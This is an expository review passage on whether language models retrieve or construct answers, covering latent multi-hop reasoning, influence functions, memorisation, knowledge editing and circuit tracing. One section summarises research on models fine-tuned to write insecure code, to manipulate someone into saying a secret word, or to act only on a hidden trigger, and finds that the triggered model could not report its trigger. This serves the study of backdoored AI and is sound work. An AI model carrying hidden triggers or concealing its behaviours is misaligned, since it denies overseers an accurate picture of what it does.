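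Another way to make a stored answer useless is to change the rules of a familiar task. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), for example by asking models to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and we carry at nine rather than ten. Under this rule, 35 plus 48 is 84 instead of 83. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

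A model that answers 83 may be reciting, as the title suggests, or it may be constructing the answer with the wrong procedure. A person who has added in base 10 since childhood could make the same mistake by carrying at ten out of habit. The failures therefore show that models depend on familiar material, but not whether that material is an answer or a method. The successes are more informative, since few texts contain sums in base 9.

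A smaller change is to edit a single question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tests this on school mathematics problems in 11 languages, using three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to think by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took the problems each model had solved at least once in ten attempts without thinking. They then either altered one number, which changed the answer, or reworded the problem without changing its meaning.

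After the number changed, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without thinking and 20% with thinking, a sign that it had memorised those answers. It answered 81% of the reworded problems correctly without thinking and 99% with thinking. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some answers but worked out most afresh.

The 32% figure probably overstates memorisation, because about a tenth of the edits mistakenly left the correct answer unchanged, and a problem counted towards the 32% if any of ten attempts produced the old answer. But the remaining 68% overstates construction, because the researchers counted only how often the old answer came back. A model guessing at random would also have rarely given the old answer, so the test doesn't show that the models reached the new one. The 81% figure is also hard to interpret, because the models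 had qualified for each problem by solving it once in ten attempts. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so the models would probably have missed a few of the problems on a second try even with the wording unchanged.

The effect of thinking fits construction better than retrieval. On much harder competition problems, the same models rarely gave the right answer before writing it in their thinking, which makes sense if the solutions take more steps than a model can carry out without writing them down.

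A model can still use a stored method on a problem that has been edited so that no stored answer fits. Nwadike and colleagues remark that a model that has seen 10,000 problems of one type may solve the next one by something like muscle memory. The model is still constructing its answer if it applies what it learned to numbers it hasn't seen together.

### How a shortcut can pass for two steps

The simplest constructed answers combine two facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could go from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. It could also answer "the United States" because she is American, without using the year at all. Or its training data might include a page that mentions her birth and the Los Angeles Games together. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also raises the question of whether a model takes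 the steps one at a time or has learned the combined relation as a unit. A person's mother's mother, for example, is their maternal grandmother, and many texts directly state who someone's maternal grandmother is.

Thinking would let a model write down "1984" and continue from there, so researchers who study what happens inside the network switch thinking off. To rule out shortcuts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, by training the finished models a little further on these facts. The models learned, for instance, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, so no earlier text could have connected Russ with Showing.

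The models practised on two-fact questions about 450 couples. The researchers then asked about 243 other couples, whose facts the models had learned only separately. All four models could state the individual facts, and they could usually name the city where a person's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they didn't write out the steps, they did no better than chance.

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But training on a shared document can teach the model to connect Russ with Showing directly. The model would then be retrieving an association that no sentence stated and that was only suggested by the names being close together, which fits neither definition well. Success on real facts is hard to interpret for the same reason, since related facts often appear on the same page.

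The clearest positive result came from combining invented facts with real ones. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts and about 65% of those about the real ones. If combining the facts added no errors, it should have answered about 64% of the two-fact questions correctly, but it managed roughly 20%. Since no document could have linked the fictional woman to Scala's creator, the model must have constructed those answers, but it evidently lost most of its accuracy in combining the facts.

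### Facts a model can state but not use

Experiments with much smaller networks suggest why the models could use Scala's creator but not Hay's birthplace. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer networks on artificial facts made of symbols. Some facts appeared both alone and in two-step training questions, and the rest appeared only alone. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions when the fact needed for the last step had already appeared in other two-step questions. When that fact had only appeared alone, their accuracy stayed near chance, even though they could state the fact correctly.

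Zhang and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. When a question concerns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on to the output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to find her birthplace. Training never required the upper layers to do this for a fact that appeared only alone. The researchers then built a network whose upper and lower halves shared weights, so that whatever one half learned was available to the other. This network could therefore combine the facts in every arrangement.

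This fits what Balesni and colleagues found. Llama 3 8B had probably seen Scala's creator mentioned in many contexts during pretraining, including some where it had to start from a description of the language instead of its name. It had seen Hay's birthplace only in statements about Hay. These networks had learned only symbols, so it is uncertain whether the explanation holds for large models.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which the newly learned fact comes first. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights learned false facts about real people and things, for example that someone had become a citizen of Japan. They could state 97–100% of these facts, and they already knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the last step. But when asked questions like "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?", they were right only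 about 30% of the time. In a quarter to a half of their mistakes, they gave the answer to the first step, such as "Japan". These mistakes are hard to explain as retrieval, because nobody writes that Japan is a head of state, and the models seem instead to have started constructing an answer without finishing it.

With the original, true facts, the same models correctly answered slightly more than half of the two-step questions. Some of those answers may be stored, since an article about a person can easily mention the leader of her country. Shi then changed the training so that the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" produced nearly the same hidden state as the word "Japan". Accuracy on the questions with false facts rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than on those with true facts. Because the facts were false, hardly any of these answers can have come from training text.

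Cummins's standard is that a belief must be able to serve as a premise. By that standard, a model that has learned to say "Japan" through ordinary fine-tuning doesn't yet believe that she is Japanese, at least while thinking is off. With thinking on, the model can write "Japan" down, read it back, and then use it as a premise like any other.

Some models can't join two facts even when the prompt contains both. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompts gave three people's birth years and stated whose birth year each of three other people shared. Every model gave the right year for people in the first group at least 99% of the time. For the second group, most models were close to the 33% expected from guessing, and only certain models with 8 billion weights reached about 50%. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about fifteen times as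 much text, which may be why it did better in the experiment with Russ and Hay.

### The element whose number is Tesla's age at death

The largest models do considerably better. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Only the number links these two facts, so probably no document mentions both. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also left out descriptions such as "the 17th US president", which writers use so often for Andrew Johnson that a model can treat the phrase as his name.

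Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions without thinking. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 about 10% and 4%. The Gemini and Opus scores are from runs with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's thinking, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and marked any response that contained thinking as wrong. He estimates a slightly under 10% chance that undetected thinking seriously inflated the results.

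Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so it should get about 99% of the two-fact questions right according to the formula for independent steps. With thinking, it got 96.8% right across questions with two, three and four facts. Without thinking, it did worse on two-fact questions than Opus 4, which got 31% right. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also helps models recall single facts, but that can't explain such a large gap in a model that already knew nearly all of the facts involved. The model has difficulty using one fact to find the next without writing anything down.

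We could instead treat each join between two facts as the step that might fail. Gemini makes one join successfully 60% of the time, so if the joins are independent, it should make two 36% of the time, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. It should make the three joins in a four-fact question about 22% of the time. But Gemini, like every other model, was at or near chance on those questions, so the joins can't be independent there. One plausible reason is that the network has too few layers, since each fact has to be found in a later layer than the one before.

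If so, facts that a model can look up at the same time should be easier to combine than facts it has to look up one after another. Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 got 86% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number was the sum of two similar facts. This adds one easy step, which both models could do by itself, but their scores fell to 7% and 36%.

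By Dennett's test of swift derivation, Opus 4.5 therefore implicitly believes nearly all of these answers if brief thinking counts as swift, but only a minority if it doesn't. A person who had to name the element without first stopping to say "86" might not do much better.

Greenblatt also put the necessary facts into the prompt as tables, so Opus 4.5 only had to match one entry to the next. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, the model answered every two- and three-step question correctly, and more than three-quarters of the four-step ones, still without writing out any reasoning. Opus 4.5 can evidently follow a chain of several steps this way, but it has trouble recalling a fact from its weights partway through.

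## Evidence from what the training text did and did not state

Greenblatt could only assume that no document connects Nikola Tesla's age at death with radon, because outsiders can't search the text that Gemini and Claude were trained on. Researchers who have a model's training text can look for such a document and estimate how much it affected the answer. Researchers can also write the training text themselves and leave the answer out.

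### Searching for a match

The simplest method, text matching, searches the training text for the answer or for a run of tokens from the model's output. Few models allow this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training text is fully open and indexed for searching.

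Finding a model's answer in its training text shows that the answer was available to the model, but not that the model used it. A direct test would be to remove the matching document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the answers. Doing this for millions of documents would be too expensive.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of adding or removing a document without training the model again. They come from statistics, where they measure how much a single data point changes a result. For a document $x$, the influence on an answer is

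$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss changes with each weight, so $-\nabla L$ is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training text rises as the weights move. Its inverse reduces the push in directions where the rest of the text holds the weights firmly in place. Finally, $\nabla f$ describes which changes in the weights make the answer more probable. A document gets a high score if it pushes the weights in a direction that favours the answer. A score of 1 means that the document multiplies the answer's probability by about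 2.7.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis and colleagues tested their approximation on a smaller problem. When they removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

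### Slopes and mountains

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions for which it wrote out its steps. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations.

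| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. One such document contained JavaScript code for the equation of a line. Most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap. The researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no overlap either. Some of the overlap between slope questions came from the layout of the written steps, but most seemed to come from the method of solving them.

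This is good evidence that the models constructed their answers about slopes from a general method. The absence of the answers from the top-ranked documents is weaker evidence. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of their sample, they found answers to only three steps of the slope and equation problems, so those answers had little chance of ranking highly. The sums are a better test because, for 13 of the 20, the researchers found documents that stated the result of a step but ranked outside the top 500.

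Many factual answers were also missing from the top 500, including 70% of those for the larger model. The factual questions included the year the Beinecke Library opened, which a model can't work out. So a missing answer doesn't show that a model constructed its reply to a particular question.

The researchers had also expected a few documents to account for more of the total influence on factual answers than on mathematical ones. Individual documents did matter more for factual answers, but in the larger model the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total influence on mathematical answers. This may be noise, or it may be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, as Ruis and colleagues suggest, which would spread the influence over many documents.

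Two papers make their account more plausible, though neither traces any answers. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that models solved more problems when the prompt included advice on how to approach them than when it included relevant definitions and theorems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn more from ordinary text if they first train on abstract data generated by simple procedures.

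### Facts learned from passages that don't state them

Ruis and colleagues could score only a sample of the training text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced 5,415 facts through all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text. A typical fact was that Carleton College is in the United States.

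Keyword search was better than the researchers' influence method at finding passages that stated a fact, but those were often not the passages that most affected the model. To measure a passage's effect, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Some of the most influential passages didn't state the fact but strengthened the model's general expectations about which names and places are common.

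Part of this mismatch may come from the measurement. If a model has already learned a fact from a passage, one more training step on that passage may change little. The mismatch also shrank as models got bigger and trained on more text. Still, even a simple factual answer can depend partly on general expectations, so pure retrieval may be rarer than it looks.

A model can also rely on memorised phrases while it constructs an answer. Li and colleagues studied the written steps of OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion weights. At each token, they checked whether the probabilities it gave the 20 most likely continuations followed how often each had come after the same words in the training text. When the model had to count the fruits in a list, for instance, it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times", apparently because "appearing 5" is a common phrase. On some tasks, common phrases were the main influence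 on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. This is consistent with the results on slopes, because a model can follow a general method and still fill in one of the steps with a memorised phrase.

In another of their tasks, capitalising book titles, retrieval worked better than construction. OLMo 2 got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 26.7% when it wrote out steps. Its training text contained many of those titles correctly capitalised, and Li and colleagues think the steps only gave it more chances to make a mistake. When they asked it to capitalise the first letter of the last word instead, which is not how titles are normally printed, it got 47.8% right directly and 53.1% with steps.

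### Copies that a model could have worked out

When a model reproduces a passage of its training text word for word, it seems natural to conclude that it memorised the passage. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, argue that this is only sometimes true. They examined every training passage for which a Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly, and sorted these passages into three groups:

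- **Recitation** covers passages with at least six copies in the training text, such as software licences and verses from the Bible.
- **Reconstruction** covers passages that follow a simple pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- **Recollection** covers everything else, including passages that the model had seen only a few times.

A model that can count could continue the pattern in the second example without having seen it, so the output counts as construction even though it is identical to a training document. Recitation made up most of the passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

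In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) doubt that recollection is a separate process. They trained classifiers to sort passages into these groups, plus a group of passages the model hadn't memorised, using only the Pythia models' attention patterns. The classifiers did worst on recollection, with an F1 score of 64.7, where 100 would mean they had found every passage in the group and put no others there. When the researchers instead divided passages into those the model could largely guess from the opening, those it had to recall, and those it hadn't memorised, the lowest F1 score was 89.0. Having fewer groups makes the task easier, but the new division still did better than any with four groups after the researchers adjusted for this.

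Dentan and colleagues also found that guessed passages depended more on the lower layers, while recalled ones depended on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. This suggests that guessing and recalling are physically different processes in the network. However, attention patterns also reflect the text itself. A repetitive passage produces a repetitive pattern, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise kinds of text rather than ways of producing it.

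### A city known only by its distances

With all of these methods, researchers start from an answer and look for its source. They can avoid the search by fine-tuning a model on text that implies a fact but never states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short statements per city, each giving either the distance or the compass direction between the city and another place.

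A single distance can't identify a city, because a circle of places on the globe lies at that distance. Two such circles cross at no more than two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. Nearly all the places the researchers used were at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just name a neighbouring city. They also added random errors of up to 200 km to keep the model from matching the distances to figures it had already memorised.

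When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, without thinking and with none of the distances in the prompt, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five cities. It could also use what it had learned to identify local food, giving a 57% probability to the correct dish when the other four options came from nearby countries.

The result depends heavily on the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model took it for Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. It seems to have found the right region and then named the most famous city there. The training method also matters. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with Gemma 3 12B.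 The model learned almost nothing about the cities' identities when training adjusted all its layers, but did better when training adjusted only one.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without letting it reason before answering, and it did no better than chance at identifying the city. They conclude that the fine-tuned model probably worked out the city during training. If so, it had already combined the distances and only had to recall the result when asked. The answer wasn't retrieved in the strict sense, because no text had stated it. But a philosopher who thinks that people believe only what they have stored could say that the model already believed City 50337 was Paris.

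#### Coins and functions

The same researchers trained models on single coin flips, with each model seeing coins with a bias of either 0.7 or 0.8. Telling these biases apart with 90% reliability requires at least 122 flips, so no single document could reveal the bias. When the researchers asked for the bias, every model preferred 0.8. But the models trained on 0.8 gave it a higher probability than the others did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to correctly identify which bias 22 out of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. The models trained on 0.7 therefore contained information about the bias even though their preferred answer was wrong.

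In another test, a model was given pairs of inputs and outputs for 19 unnamed functions, such as 19 and 6 for the function that divides by 3 and rounds down. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but it did poorly on functions that both multiplied and added. It also did poorly when it had to apply one function to the result of another, scoring only 6 percentage points above the baseline.

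### "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

A model can also learn a habit that its training text never describes. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to take the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, guaranteed one. The training examples never labelled either option as risky, but the models could still say afterwards that they preferred risk.

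Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with smaller open models. Models trained to take risks described themselves correctly every time, and models trained to write insecure computer code did so in 82–85% of their responses. Other models learned a game in which they had to get someone to say a secret word without saying it themselves. They answered questions about the word correctly 56–72% of the time, depending on the word and the training method.

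A model's description of itself can be accurate even if it doesn't draw on observations of the model's own behaviour. Wang and colleagues found they could replace the fine-tuning for risk with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's hidden states. In models trained to be safe, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the original model already had a general representation of caution, and that training only made it more active. This would affect both the model's choices and its description of itself.

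If that is right, the model's description of its behaviour is accurate because a single structure causes both, which is close to what Davies requires for tacit knowledge. Each habit also seems to have its own structure. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vector for risk to a model and asked about its code, or added the vector for code and asked about risk, the model reported the habit they asked about only 10–22% of the time.

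Wang and colleagues also report a clear failure, in a model they trained to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model learned to do this almost perfectly, but when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, it did worse than a model without the training. A dispositionalist would have to say that this model matches only part of the stereotype for believing that it has the habit. *Looking Inward* (2024) gives stronger evidence that models have some information about themselves that is not in their training text. Models that had learned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions changed when researchers changed the behaviour.

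### Stated a thousand times and still out of reach

The hidden cities show that a model can state a fact that no training text states. Models can also fail to state facts that their training text repeats many times. For a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One biography gives Anya Briar Forger's date of birth (October 2, 1996), birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work.

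Researchers trained small networks on biographies until the networks could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. When the training text had one biography for each person, the networks answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name in the biographies. A network with 682 million weights that had seen each biography 1,350 times did hardly any better.

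The researchers then wrote five biographies of each person, with the same facts in different words and a different order. Accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained probes to predict each fact from the networks' hidden states at various points in the biography. In the network trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict Anya's employer only about 2% of the time until the words immediately before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The network had apparently learned to associate Meta with the combination of her birthday, birthplace and degree rather than with her name. In the network trained on varied biographies, probes could predict nearly all her details as soon as her name appeared.

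Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment most resembles a test in which Calderon and colleagues gave models the opening of a Wikipedia article. The first network would pass that test but fail Calderon and colleagues' direct questions. It would also fail Davies's main condition, because only one sequence of words leads it to the employer. A larger model trained to think might be able to write out the biography first and read the answer from it.

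This may partly explain why models often store obscure facts but can't recall them, since fewer people have written about those facts in different ways. However, the networks in this experiment saw little besides biographies, and the much greater variety of real training text may help with obscure facts too. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some of the people, the networks also got better at answering questions about the rest. Even with a single biography of each person, the networks answered 86.6% of questions correctly if the original training included questions and answers, instead of these coming afterwards.

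### Paraphrases, fragments and translations

Showing that a training text doesn't imply a fact is much harder than showing that it doesn't contain a particular sentence. Many of the influential documents that answered the factual questions put to the Command R models were in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for an English sentence would have missed them. Chang and colleagues used a language model to recognise passages that supported a fact in any wording. When they checked 100 accepted passages and 100 rejected ones, they found that the model had misjudged 13% of the accepted passages and 11% of the rejected ones.

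A model can learn a passage from pieces too short to count as a match. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers fine-tuned models on specially built sets of text, some of which contained only short fragments of a chosen passage. The models learned to complete six such passages, although a search for longer runs of shared tokens would have found nothing.

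Influence functions don't depend on wording, but their scores are approximate and can miss documents that mattered. For the Command R models, Ruis and colleagues estimated the Hessian from 100,000 documents. They left out the weights that move information between tokens and ignored the effect of fine-tuning, so a document that mattered mainly through either could have received a low score. Nobody has checked such scores by retraining a model of this size from scratch.

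Invented names avoid most of these problems, but they are good evidence only about the facts that researchers have invented.

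## Evidence from tracing the computation behind an answer

Training text can show where an answer might have come from, but not how the network produced it. Researchers who have a model's weights can record the hidden states during a forward pass, alter or block some of them, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the model was relying on those states. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may have served the same function.

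### Recalling who owns Beats Music

Even a simple retrieved answer takes several steps. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced these steps in two early models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), as the models completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The study used about 1,200 sentences for each model, all of which that model completed correctly.

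Each layer of these networks has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions and consists of many separate units called heads. The feed-forward part processes each position separately.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name. The hidden state there accumulates information about the subject layer by layer, including much that isn't needed to complete the sentence. The researchers examined this information by converting the hidden state into token scores, as if it were the network's final output. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off several consecutive early feed-forward sublayers, but by less than 30% when they switched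 off attention instead.

Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the sentence, and information about the subject follows. The researchers found this order by stopping the last token from attending to earlier words, a few layers at a time. The probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the non-subject words in earlier layers.

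Finally, attention picks out the attribute that completes the sentence. In 68% of the sentences tested on GPT-2, the attention part of at least one layer gave its highest score to the final answer. Just before this step, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention did more than copy the top candidate from there. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject's name to the answer, much like an entry in a table.

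The last step most resembles lookup. The earlier steps are more like gathering everything associated with Beats Music and then using "is owned by" to select from it. A model could gather the right information and still fail to select it, which from the outside would look like the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found. However, the evidence comes from small models and short sentences, and converting hidden states into tokens shows only approximately what they represent, especially in the early layers.

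### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

The feed-forward parts had already attracted attention because of an experiment in which researchers rewrote facts in them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began with a method called causal tracing, which involves running the model on the same sentence three times. In the first run, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state, $h$, from the first run. The effect of that state is

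$$\text{IE}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, } h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, much larger than attention's 1.6.

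Meng and colleagues then treated the feed-forward weights in one layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of activity that represents the Space Needle, and the value $v_*$ is a pattern that leads the network to say "Paris". Their editing method, ROME, replaces the weight matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \quad \text{which makes } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

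Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur together. Using $C$ limits how much the change disturbs other facts.

After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for practically every edited statement and for 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit wasn't meant to affect, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text in which he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer for the iconic landmark in Seattle, which is consistent with the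 reversal curse.

The success of an edit does not show that it changed the place where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared editing success with causal tracing results for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and a related method edit. Yet edits to layer 6 achieved an average success score of 99%, and edits to almost any other layer scored above 96%. Edits to layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

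When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to predict. But the results were similar for less reliable editing methods, and for attempts to erase or strengthen a fact, where tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that changing one layer can override information that the network accumulates over many others. A successful edit therefore shows that a fact could be stored in the edited layer, but doesn't establish that the model stores it there.

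This weakens Budding's argument, based on editing experiments, that language models have tacit knowledge. If one change alters every answer about the Eiffel Tower, a single structure controls those answers after the edit. But the researchers may have created that structure, and the original answers may have come from several different ones.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used similar interventions to trace answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku constructed. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, built from 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to graph the features that led to an answer, then tested the graph by changing those features in the original model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.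 They published only selected successes, so their cases show that the model can construct answers in these ways but not how often it does.

When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals in general made the model name something that wasn't a capital.

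In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with the features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would be unlikely from a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

Both steps in this chain look like lookup, since many texts say that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The answer is constructed because the network uses the result of the first lookup to carry out the second. The same graph also contained the shortcut, so the swap doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had only the shortcut.

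*Layer-Order Inversion* disputes the idea that language models answer questions with more steps by working through them one step at a time. The researchers copied hidden states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into a second prompt designed to make the model put their content into words, and recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each fact. For two-step questions, the intermediate fact became readable at an earlier layer than the answer, as expected. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, at the end of the question, but the first intermediate fact became readable only between layers 5 and 6, at the subject's name.

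The researchers propose that the early layers recall many related items at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. This would extend Geva and colleagues' account of single facts to whole chains. However, readings from early layers are noisy, and a question's wording can suggest its answer. If a four-step question ends by asking for a continent, only a few answers are possible even before the network computes any of the steps. An answer that appears early may therefore be a guess that later steps confirm or replace. Swapping an intermediate fact in a four-step question would better test whether the model relies on that fact.

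Finding the intermediate fact doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models identified the fact correctly but their higher layers often didn't use it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Llama 3 8B correctly answered only 48% of the questions for which it knew every separate fact. The figure was 59% for two-step questions and 41% for four-step questions. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a more extreme failure with invented people. For a held-out group, the models could name a person's friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's birthday, but they almost never gave the right date when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend. So the route from Dallas to Austin may work as well as it does because training gave the model a lot of practice with cities, states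 and capitals.

### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku also completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. Because a model produces one token at a time, it could instead have improvised most of the line and selected a rhyme only at the end.

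The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, a line about a bot whose responses were never flawed led to one about trying "to be helpful and green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their 30 million features missed some plans.

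Finding words that end with a given sound seems like lookup, but choosing one that also suits a hungry animal is closer to answering a constrained question. A model could therefore start this kind of search within a forward pass, without writing out a list of candidates.

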